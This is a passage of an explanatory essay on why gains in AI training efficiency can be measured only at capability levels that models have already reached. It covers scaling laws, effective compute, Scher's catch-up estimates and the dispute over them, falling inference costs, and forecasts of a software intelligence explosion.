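# Why algorithmic efficiency cannot be measured for AI capability levels not yet reached

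## Training compute, scaling and the meaning of algorithmic efficiency

In artificial intelligence, an algorithm is more efficient if it needs less computation to train a model to a given level of performance. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year over the past decade, so each year's methods get the same result with about a third of the previous year's computation. Forecasters use such rates to predict when AI systems will have particular abilities. However, these rates can only be measured by comparing methods at a level of performance that models have already reached, and the forecasts are mostly about levels that no model has reached.

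### Compute, recipes and scaling laws

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train the network by running it on examples, measuring its error, and adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce that error. A language model trains on text split into short pieces called tokens, and its task is to predict the next token.

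Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple way to count it for the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Running the network on one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections to the parameters takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A network with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore uses 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, estimates that the largest known run as of mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Its *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown about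 fivefold a year since 2020, or some 10,000-fold in all.

Everything else about how a model is made is its recipe: the network's architecture, the training method and the data. Researchers often call this the "algorithm". *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses the term to cover the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and even how a developer splits a compute budget between a bigger network and more text. Anson Ho argued in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026 that better data may account for most of the recent gains, which would make "algorithmic progress" something of a misnomer, though the term is still used.

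Performance can be any measure on which a model either reaches a given level or does not, such as its error in predicting text, its share of correct answers on a test, or a composite score. The frontier is the highest level that any model has reached at a given date. In mid-September 2026, for example, the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, was the 166 points scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A score of 180 was then beyond the frontier.

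With the recipe held fixed, more compute usually gives a better model. Compute buys two things, a larger network and more text to train it on, and each removes a different source of error. The two have to grow together. Kaplan and colleagues found that a developer who enlarges only one of them soon gets diminishing returns, and that a network eight times larger needs roughly five times the data to avoid a penalty. A later formula, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, took as their starting point, shows the structure plainly:

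L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's prediction error (its "loss"), N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs. The second term shrinks as N grows, and the third shrinks as D grows. E is constant because no model can perfectly predict what comes next in a text.

A fitted curve of this kind, relating a recipe's performance to its training compute, model size or data, is called a scaling law. In its simplest form, from Kaplan and colleagues, the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^20). The relation held across eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but it is an empirical pattern. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on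 the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) cautions that a scaling law may summarise what happens without fully explaining why. Kaplan and colleagues also noted that their curve must eventually flatten, since the loss cannot fall to zero.

### What an efficiency gain is

Better training recipes also improve models, and the obvious way to report the improvement is in points, such as a rise in accuracy from 89% to 94% between last year's recipe and this year's. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, explained why such gains are hard to add up. Each task has its own unit, and equal gains in points can be unequal achievements. Going from 89% to 94% accuracy removes a little under half of the errors, whereas going from 94.99% to 99.99% removes all but about one in five hundred. A higher score may also be due more to extra compute than to a better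 recipe.

Sorting algorithms can be compared directly because every correct one produces the same sorted list, and they differ only in the computing resources they use. Hernandez and Brown applied this approach to machine learning by holding performance constant and comparing the training compute needed to reach it.

Written out, the measure has two parts. Let F(P) be the training compute that a recipe needs to reach performance level P. The efficiency gain of a new recipe over an old one at that level is

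G(P) = F_old(P) / F_new(P).

If the old recipe needs 10^25 FLOP to reach P and the new one needs 2 × 10^24, then G(P) = 5, meaning the new recipe is five times as efficient at level P. Ho and colleagues likewise call an algorithm two times better if it gets the same benchmark result with half the compute.

Real values of F do fall like this. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) looked for the models trained with the least compute that could score 15% on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The compute required fell about 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. Fifteen per cent is a low bar, and the result depends on whose models are compared, since the drop was 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

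Gundlach and colleagues start from compute instead of the performance level. They define a function f(C) such that the new recipe, with compute C/f(C), matches what the old recipe does with C. This is the same quantity, because if the old recipe reaches P with compute C, then F_old(P) = C and F_new(P) = C/f(C), and dividing the first by the second gives f(C). Their notation shows that the gain is a function of compute, so it can differ from one scale to another.

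### The shifted curve

A graph can show algorithmic efficiency with capability on the vertical axis and training compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each step to the right multiplies compute by ten. In the simplest case, a training recipe is a straight line that climbs to the right. A better recipe's line lies further left because it reaches every capability level with less compute. In the example above, the horizontal distance between the lines is a factor of 5, or 0.7 orders of magnitude.

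Suppose, for illustration, that capability rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and that the old recipe reaches 50 points with 10^25 FLOP.

| Training compute | Capability, old recipe | Capability, new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 43 | 50 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 50 | 57 |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 57 | 64 |

The new recipe reaches 50 points with a fifth of the compute (a horizontal reading of the shift), or 57 points instead of 50 with the same 10^25 FLOP (a vertical reading). Developers can use the improvement either way. OpenAI's move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly provided the same ability at lower cost, while a lab that wants the best model it can build keeps its compute budget and takes the extra points. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress in both directions, as the yearly fall in compute at a given capability and as the yearly rise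 in capability at a given compute budget.

The vertical reading leads to effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a reference recipe. If the new recipe is five times as efficient as the old one, a run of 10^25 FLOP with it has an effective compute of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount the old recipe would need to match it. OpenAI compared this adjustment to correcting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012. Effective compute needs a stated reference recipe, just as constant dollars need a base year.

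Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so growth in one multiplies growth in the other. Hernandez and Brown combined a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 with a 25-fold efficiency gain in image recognition, and got a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They called this the more speculative part of their paper. Genewein and colleagues multiply annual growth factors of 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10. They also cite an estimate of 6 for algorithms, which would double the annual growth factor and make a 32-fold difference over five years.

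All of this assumes the two lines are parallel. If they aren't, the gain at 50 points differs from the gain at 40 or 70, and no single number converts compute into effective compute everywhere on the graph. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that the lines are not parallel for some important changes of recipe.

Even where the new line is to the left of the old one, so that the same capability takes less compute, the same compute may not produce more capability. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model picks up much of the larger one's skill for a fraction of the compute. This moves the line left at capability levels the large model has already reached. But suppose a lab has never trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Ho notes in an essay for Epoch AI that distillation will not make the lab's next 10^25-FLOP model more capable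 than its best existing one, because the gains depend on having a more capable model to learn from.

### Why forecasters want the number

Much of the interest in G(P) comes from the debate over a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software alone, with hardware held fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains how this could happen. Once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, each better recipe makes them more capable or lets more copies run on the same chips, and this stronger workforce finds the next recipe sooner. Diminishing returns slow this process, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Whether progress accelerates depends on how much efficiency a given increase in research effort produces, so forecasters compare past efficiency gains with the past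 growth of research effort. Forethought began with an estimate that training efficiency doubles about every eight months (2.8 times a year), judged it conservative because it leaves out improvements made after the main phase of training, and settled on about six months (4 times a year). Ho's own best guess for Epoch AI is nearer 10 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, and the higher rate on its own would make an explosion look much more likely. An explosion would also take models far past today's frontier, so the forecast depends on the rate of efficiency gains at those higher capability levels.

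In the table of invented numbers, suppose that 10^25 FLOP is the most compute anyone has used with either recipe. Both scores of 50 are then measurements, and dividing the old recipe's compute by the new recipe's gives the gain of 5 at that level. The new recipe's 57 is also a measurement, but the old recipe's 57 is a guess made by extending the line, and nobody has run either recipe far enough to score 64. Researchers can compute G(P) only where they know both F_old(P) and F_new(P). The question is what they can learn about G(P) where one or both are missing.

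## Measuring efficiency at a level that models have already reached

When several models have reached the same level at different times, both compute figures in G(P) exist, and measuring the gain is mostly a matter of recording and comparing each model's release date, score and estimated training compute. Researchers use the term catch-up progress for the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached.

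An analyst first chooses a threshold, such as a score of 50 on some index. The analyst lists the models that score at least 50 and keeps only those that used less compute than every earlier model on the list. The analyst then plots the compute of the remaining models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope is the rate of progress. Suppose four models score at least 50: one released in January 2024 with 10^25 FLOP, one in September 2024 with 2 × 10^25, one in January 2025 with 2 × 10^24 and one in January 2026 with 4 × 10^23. The analyst excludes the September model because it used more compute than the first. The other three lie on a line along which compute falls fivefold a year, or halves about every five months.

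The ratio between two records only approximates G(P), because G(P) compares the compute each recipe needs to reach P, while a record is the compute used to train a model that scored P or higher. A model that scores 58 counts at the 50 threshold with all of its compute, though its recipe could have reached 50 with less. Developers rarely stop a run at the exact score that someone later picks as a threshold. An analyst who can retrain the old models and measure how much compute each one has used when it reaches P avoids most of this problem.

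### Retraining image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown measured efficiency in image recognition at the level of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Their copy of AlexNet reached 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, meaning that the right label was among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the images. They then took public re-implementations of later networks, made few changes to the suggested training settings, and counted how many epochs, or passes through the training set, each network needed to match AlexNet. For EfficientNet, the last in the series, they got the training figures from its developers. They calculated each network's compute by multiplying the number of epochs by the number of images per epoch and the number of operations per image.

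AlexNet was trained for 90 epochs. GoogLeNet, the next network to set an efficiency record, matched AlexNet's accuracy in about an eleventh as many epochs, but each epoch used 2.6 times as much computation, so the overall efficiency gain was 4.3×. Two versions of ShuffleNet raised the gain over AlexNet to 21× and then 25×. EfficientNet matched AlexNet in four epochs with half the operations per epoch, a 44× gain over seven years. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law at its original pace would have made hardware 11 times as efficient.

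Part of the 44× comes from how long AlexNet's developers trained the model rather than from better recipes. Hernandez and Brown pointed out that AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs. The last 28 epochs added only 0.3 percentage points but made up almost a third of the compute. If the original run had stopped at epoch 62, the same calculation would have given 30×.

The training schedule mattered more. The usual schedule for these networks cuts the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the parameters, by a factor of ten at intervals, and many networks passed AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, just after a cut. When Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cuts with a smooth decline, the measured efficiency gain often rose by two to four times, while the networks' final accuracy barely changed. They also found that shrinking ResNet-50 to a size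 better suited to AlexNet's accuracy was enough to make it 2.1 times as efficient at reaching that accuracy. The compute needed for an old level depends on whether anybody has tried to reach it with less compute, and developers mostly tune training for performance at the end of a long run.

The choice of threshold made less difference than Hernandez and Brown had feared. At ResNet-50's level of 92.9% accuracy, efficiency rose 10× in four years, doubling every 17 months. The gains varied much more by task. Compute for machine translation fell 61× in three years, and compute for playing the video game Dota at a fixed level fell 5× in two months, though the Dota figure comes from one team rerunning its own project. Even for ImageNet the rate is uncertain. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) later estimated that the compute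 for a fixed level halves every 9 months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months is within that interval.

### Language models from 2023 to 2025

Retraining dozens of large language models would cost too much, so analysts use published scores and outside estimates of compute. In December 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, applied the threshold method to recent models in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher used compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks, then set thresholds five points apart and fitted a line at each.

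| Index score reached | Record-setting models | First to last record | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 to Aug 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 to Apr 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 to Jul 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 to Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025 to Sep 2025 | 26× |
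| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025 to Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025 to Sep 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | Aug 2025 to Sep 2025 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | Aug 2025 to Sep 2025 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | Aug 2025 to Sep 2025 | 6× |

The median of these slopes is 16× a year, or a halving every 2.9 months. Scher also took a weighted mean of the slopes on a logarithmic scale, giving more weight to thresholds with many record-setters and none to those at 50 and above. The result was 57× a year, rounded to 60× in the title. The threshold at 45 alone contributes nearly a third of that weighted mean, and without it the same weights give about 25× a year.

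Both figures are far above the rate of about 3× a year (a halving of the compute required roughly every eight months) that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated statistically for 2012 to 2023. Their estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Scher's scores also reflect post-training, the later phase that teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason at length.

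The slopes are extreme because the records at 50 span five weeks and those at 45 less than seven months, and the fit converts any change in that time into a yearly rate. Anson Ho gives the starkest example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold fall in compute every month would compound to a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. The comparison mostly reflects differences between two companies' training runs rather than a month of research progress.

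Errors in compute estimates can also distort the result, because the method keeps the lowest figure at each date. An estimate that is too low sets a record, while one that is too high usually does no harm. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year, before Epoch AI's database was found to have the wrong compute for a couple of small models. Missing models distort the start of the trend. GPT-4, with a score of 21.5, counts as the first model to reach 5, 10, 15 and 20, because weaker models before it lacked either a score or a compute estimate. The compute for its whole training run is therefore treated as the compute needed to reach a score of 5 in March 2023.

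### The dispute over Scher's result

One reader objected in the comments that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Meta and xAI are commonly thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient recipes. If such a model is the first to reach a capability level, the next company to reach it will look much more efficient without having discovered anything. The reader wanted separate figures for catching up with Llama or Grok and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, because an average of the two would not describe either case accurately.

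Scher had already recalculated each slope, leaving out one record-setting model at a time. Llama 3.1 held a record at only one threshold, and it was not the most influential model there. Grok 3 was influential at the threshold of 45, but the slope there was still 3.5 orders of magnitude a year without it. When Scher reran everything with both models removed, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The reader accepted that the original claim was wrong, but added that a drop of that size from removing one or two data points was a sign of fragility, and preferred the median.

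The reader argued more convincingly from the spread of the results. The method's answers range from 2× to 30,000×, and to 10^16 and beyond when less certain compute estimates are included, so it is sensitive to choices that should not matter. Scher replied that the spread shows only that no single number deserves confidence, and that even the low end of the plausible results is above 3× a year. The reader agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress, but expected the true rate to be below Scher's because developers of later models train more directly for the benchmarks and because test questions leak into training data over time. Scher's overall estimate was 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

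Epoch AI's researchers ran into the same problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their threshold calculation, on a different index, gave a median of about 10× a year and a range from 2× to 400×. They put it in an appendix because they thought there was too little data for it to be reliable. Scher found this unconvincing because their preferred method used 12 models from the Llama families, fewer than the threshold calculation used.

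The threshold method measures the best result anyone has achieved, including the effects of luck and specialisation. A larger sample does not fix this problem, because the model that used the least compute in a large pool is a more extreme case than its counterpart in a small one. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* reports a 50-fold fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score, based on the models from ten major developers that used the least compute. The average gain shared by developers between early 2023 and late 2024 was only 7.5×. Efficiency also varied widely between companies and within them. One company's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as its models at the 10th. With that much variation, adding hundreds of models from small developers was bound to turn up some that used very little compute, and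 the measured fall grew from 50-fold to 8,000-fold.

Scher also proposed a test based on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which came out on 29 September 2025 and scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that within a year the least compute used to reach 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The critical reader forecast about 3 × 10^23, a nearly 13-fold fall, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. The forecasts are close, even though the two disagreed about whether the method could be trusted. The year has passed, and neither appears to have published the outcome. Checking the forecasts would require a compute estimate for whichever small model holds the record, and developers often keep those figures to themselves. It would also require scores on the index as it stood in 2025, and Scher expected Artificial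 Analysis to change the index's benchmarks.

The range matters for policy. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year, the upper one from Scher. Some regulatory proposals would have authorities monitor training runs above a compute threshold. Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a run of 10^26 FLOP. Three years later, at 3× a year, a developer could reproduce it with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still a large project. At 60× a year, the developer would need only about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, 8,000 times less. Catch-up progress is the right measure here because the capability already exists.

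### The cost of running models

Training compute used to be a fair proxy for the cost of a given level of capability. It is a worse proxy for reasoning models, which use much more compute each time they run because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. As a sanity check, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, scored higher on the index and took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, compared with 8.6 × 10^24 for the older model. The training figures alone imply that the compute needed fell by nearly 50× a year. But the newer model wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million, and running it cost about $38 instead of $3.40 by Scher's estimate, which offset some of the saving in training.

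Scher did not think this a serious flaw, at least for questions of catastrophic risk, because the sums are small. In one experiment, language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critical reader replied that running costs are large enough to matter for economically valuable work near the limit of what models can do. Developers can also trade in the other direction, training a small model for longer so that it needs less compute to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much training compute reduces the compute needed for each run by a factor of about 10. A fall in training compute at a fixed score may therefore reflect a shift of compute from training to running rather than a better training recipe.

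*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) estimated how fast the cost of running a model fell for a given benchmark score between April 2024 and November 2025. It calculated the cost of each benchmark run by multiplying the tokens the model read and wrote by the lowest market price at the time. Among the models that gave the best score for their price, the cost fell 5.3× a year on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, and 11.7× a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, the estimate was 4.7× a year, but the 90% interval ran from 0.7× to 32×, which includes no fall at all.

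Prices also reflect sellers' profits and the cost of chips. To remove profit, the paper analyzes open-weight models separately. Anyone can download and host these models, so competition should keep their prices near cost. Their prices fell 4.6× a year on the science exam and 4.7× on the mathematics. Chips of a given performance get about 30% cheaper each year, and adjusting for that reduces the declines to 3.2× and 3.3×. The paper therefore estimates algorithmic progress in running models at about 3× a year.

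*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the agreement between this figure and the eight-month halving time for pre-training as support for both, but notes that the running-cost figure rests on two benchmarks and a small group of open models over a short period. The figure also holds only for the open models with the best value for money. For all open models together, the same adjusted calculation gives 1.9× a year on the mathematics and 0.85× on the science exam, where the price of a given score fell by only about 1.2× a year, more slowly than chips got cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues suspect that many developers were aiming at other things, such as speed. That is plausible, and it means that the 3× describes the best performers and is a poor guide to the field as a whole.

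*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026) summarises a study for Epoch AI that looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The lowest price of reaching a given score fell 47% a quarter, or 13× a year. For example, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. These prices are not adjusted for changes in hardware or profit margins, so the 13× is comparable to the 5× to 12× in *The Price of Progress*, not to its 3×.

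More important for the method, the decline slowed from 75× a year just after a model first reached a level to 4.7× a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors arrive. When Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues sorted models by score on the science exam, they found that the price fell 31× a year in the top band and 1.7× a year in the bottom band. Models reached the top band most recently, so this may be the same pattern. An average rate over many thresholds therefore depends on how many of them are new, and a yearly rate should be quoted with the age of the level.

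Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, got a much lower figure by measuring prices across the whole market instead of the cheapest offer. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and estimated each model's quality from its benchmark results. At constant quality, prices over 2025 and 2026 fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Tracking the same models from month to month, as statistical agencies do for software, would have shown a fall of about 10%. The price per completed task, for which the data cover a shorter period, stopped falling altogether because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell.

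Zhu also tested how much the quality scale affects the result. Leaving out the benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of the models (the two rankings agreed at 0.998), but it moved the measured price trend by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the headline figure. This happened because a rate at constant quality depends on the distances between the models' scores, which did change. The same problem applies to training compute, because a threshold of 65 on one version of an index may not select the same models as a threshold of 65 on the next.

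All these falling prices are for scores that some model had already achieved. Over the same months, the cost of running the best model at the time rose by 3× to 18× a year, depending on the benchmark, according to Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues. The two trends are compatible. If computation gets ten times cheaper but the next percentage point of performance takes a hundred times more of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

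## Why the measurement stops at the frontier

Below the frontier, analysts have pairs of training runs to compare, and they can at least argue about which pairs to use. The argument that nobody can measure a gain at the frontier or beyond it has three premises:

1. An efficiency gain G(P) compares the compute that two recipes need to reach the same level P.
2. Analysts observe how much compute a recipe needs to reach P only when somebody trains a model with that recipe and the model gets there.
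3. At the newest level, only the newest recipe has a run that got there. Above the newest level, no recipe has one.

At the newest level, then, analysts know F_new(P) but not F_old(P). Above it they know neither.

When only one of the two compute figures is known, the data can still set a minimum for G. Suppose again that nobody has used more than 10^25 FLOP with either of the two invented recipes in the table of shifted curves. With that amount, the old recipe scored 50 and the new one scored 57. If extra compute never makes a model worse, the old recipe needs more than 10^25 FLOP to reach 57, so G(57) is greater than 10^25 / 10^25 = 1. The true value in the example is 5, but the data show only that the new recipe is better. At a score of 64, each recipe needs more than 10^25 FLOP, and nobody knows how much more. A ratio of two numbers that have only minimums can take any positive value,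 so the data put no limit on G(64) in either direction.

| Level P | F_old(P) | F_new(P) | What the data give for G(P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many recipes have reached it (50 in the example) | Observed | Observed | A measured ratio |
| Only the newest recipe has reached it (57) | More than the largest run that fell short | Observed | A minimum |
| No recipe has reached it (64) | More than the largest run that fell short | More than the largest run that fell short | Nothing |

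Even the minimum is usually too low to be useful, because developers tend to train new recipes with far more compute than old ones. Among the models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, the top scorer on MMLU-Pro was Llama 2 70B in the earliest period and GPT-4.5, which used nearly 5,000 times as much compute, in the latest. Llama's lower score shows only that its recipe would need more than one five-thousandth of GPT-4.5's compute to match GPT-4.5. No other model in the data scored as high as GPT-4.5, so there was no pair of runs to compare. The paper's finding that compute accounts for most of the improvement therefore comes from a regression across 809 models.

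### Levels close to the limit

Optimisation software shows the problem with substituting a number for a missing measurement. Hernandez and Brown describe a benchmark of 1,892 mixed-integer problems, which ask for the best solution when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send. Bixby, the head of the software company Gurobi, compared successive releases of two commercial solvers on the same hardware and added up the time each release took on all the problems. Speed doubled about every 13 months for 21 years. But Bixby stopped each search after 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours, and recorded 30,000 seconds whenever a solver had not found the best solution by then.

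Suppose a benchmark has three problems, which an old solver would finish in 300, 3,000 and 3,000,000 seconds and a new solver finishes in 3, 30 and 300. The totals are 3,003,300 seconds and 333 seconds, so the new solver is about 9,000 times faster. With Bixby's limit, the old solver's total falls to 33,300 seconds and the new solver looks only 100 times faster. With a limit ten times longer it would look about 900 times faster. The result depends heavily on a number that has nothing to do with either solver. Hernandez and Brown thought the limit was reasonable but expected the real benchmark to be sensitive to it. They also expected that older solvers had run into it more often, which made them look better than they were. (They noted, too, that Bixby had a commercial incentive to show large progress.)

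The largest failed run of an old AI recipe gives only a lower bound on the compute the recipe needs, so an analyst shouldn't treat it as the requirement. Hernandez and Brown avoided this mistake by measuring efficiency gains only from the point when a model had demonstrated the capability. The drawback is that the measured rate then depends on which demonstrated level the analyst picks.

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated how the halving time of compute for image recognition changes with the target accuracy. They measured accuracy by the network's single best guess, a stricter standard than the top-five measure Hernandez and Brown used. The last column converts Erdil and Besiroglu's halving times into yearly rates.

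| Accuracy threshold | Halving time | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.5 months | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000× |

The halving time at the hardest threshold is more than ten times shorter than at the easiest, and about two-thirds of the difference comes from the last four points of accuracy. AlexNet had an accuracy of about 63% on this measure, and the best networks trained without extra data reached about 87%. The estimated rate becomes implausibly fast close to the best accuracy, but barely changes across the range that many networks had passed long before. This may be why Hernandez and Brown found nearly the same rate at the levels of AlexNet and ResNet-50, neither of which was close to the best at the time.

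Erdil and Besiroglu explain that developers can get an early recipe to an easy threshold by adding compute, so better recipes seem to matter little. At a hard threshold, an early recipe might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute, so better recipes seem to explain almost everything. Their fitted model, which illustrates how this happens, treats accuracy as the product of two fractions, one that grows with compute and one that grows with the number of training images. For a 2012 recipe and the 1.28 million images that AlexNet trained on, their central estimates put the image fraction at about 0.86. Even with unlimited compute, which brings the other fraction to 1, accuracy stops at about 86%. On those numbers, F_old(88%) has no finite value, and the efficiency gain at 88% is infinite. More images would raise the ceiling, but the gain would then depend on how many images the analyst allows.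 The fit is too uncertain to trust the 86% figure, but a recipe can have such a ceiling, and runs that score below the ceiling may not reveal it.

### A run that nobody made

The effective compute of a frontier model depends on the efficiency gain at that model's own capability level. Hernandez and Brown defined the term accordingly. They compared the compute needed to train the leading models of 2018 with the compute developers would have needed to scale up the models of 2012 to the same capability. By scaling up they meant adding compute and the parameters that go with it, enough data to keep the model from memorising its examples, and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that".

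Nobody had scaled up 2012 models in this way, so Hernandez and Brown's estimate of a 7.5-million-fold rise uses the 25-fold gain they could measure at AlexNet's level of image recognition. The largest runs of 2018 were for systems such as AlphaZero, which plays board games at a level that no 2012 recipe had approached. The definition requires the gain at AlphaZero's level, but the calculation uses the gain on a different task, at a level reached six years earlier. They acknowledged this and thought 25 was probably too low.

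They had first tried a different definition, based on what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge amount of compute, but dropped it because nobody could observe the answer. The closest experiment they could think of was to recruit physicists and mathematicians who did not know modern machine learning and have them work on the same problems without access to recent results, which they judged would be very expensive.

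The same gap appears at the start of Hernandez and Brown's own series. AlexNet's efficiency factor is 1 because it is the baseline, even though it reached an accuracy that no earlier system had reached. Hernandez and Brown believed that its design had saved a great deal of compute compared with enlarging those earlier systems, but they left that saving out because it was harder to quantify. The 44-fold gain therefore excludes AlexNet's own contribution. They also pointed out that such a figure can lose its meaning as the older method gets cruder. Compared with brute-force search, which tries every possibility, the gain is astronomically large and of little use. For such cases, they recommended studying the whole curve of performance against compute.

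Anson Ho recently pointed out in the Epoch AI newsletter that we cannot tell from records of released models how good GPT-4 would have been with ten times the compute and the techniques of its time. Scher noticed that if a lab in 2012 had spent enormous sums to scale up its models to the capability of 2018, compute figures would now exist for both the earlier and later models. Analysts would be measuring how much the compute needed for that capability had fallen, and they would call the result catch-up progress.

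Frontier algorithmic progress is the increase, due to better recipes, in the highest capability that developers can reach with a given amount of compute. Forecasters of a software intelligence explosion need this rate rather than the catch-up rate, because they want to know how much more capable the best models become while hardware stays fixed. To express frontier progress as a compute factor, analysts would need a run in which the older recipe reaches the new capability level, and no such run exists. Once somebody completes one, the level is one that both recipes have reached.

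Forecasters still use the counterfactual unit for levels far past the frontier. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess of about six orders of magnitude of effective compute in the first year after AI systems fully automate research at an AI company. Taken literally, the models at the end of that year would match what the recipe at its start could produce with a million times the compute. If the starting run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as Grok 4's did, the comparison run would take 5 × 10^32. Nobody can say what such a model would be able to do, so the essay extrapolates from levels that models have already passed. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on exams by about one standard deviation of human scores, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. The essay assumes that each order of magnitude adds about 1.2 standard deviations of human professional ability,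 along with more and faster copies, so six would add about 7 standard deviations. It also derives a rate of 2 to 4 standard deviations per order of magnitude from a system that plays Go, which would add 12 to 24 over six orders. The author calls the exercise speculative.

### Scores at equal compute

One objection is that developers can see progress at the frontier without this measurement. They can train a model with each of two recipes, using the same compute, and see which scores higher, even if the two models don't reach the same capability level.

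Ho's example is two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025, trained with about the same amount of compute. The newer model does far better on MMLU, the predecessor of the MMLU-Pro test. One difference in their recipes is the number of parameters used for each token. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, the newer model has 20.9 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion of them for any one token, a design known as a mixture of experts. GPT-3 used all of its 175 billion. At six operations per parameter used per token, the newer design can train on nearly 50 times as much text for the same compute.

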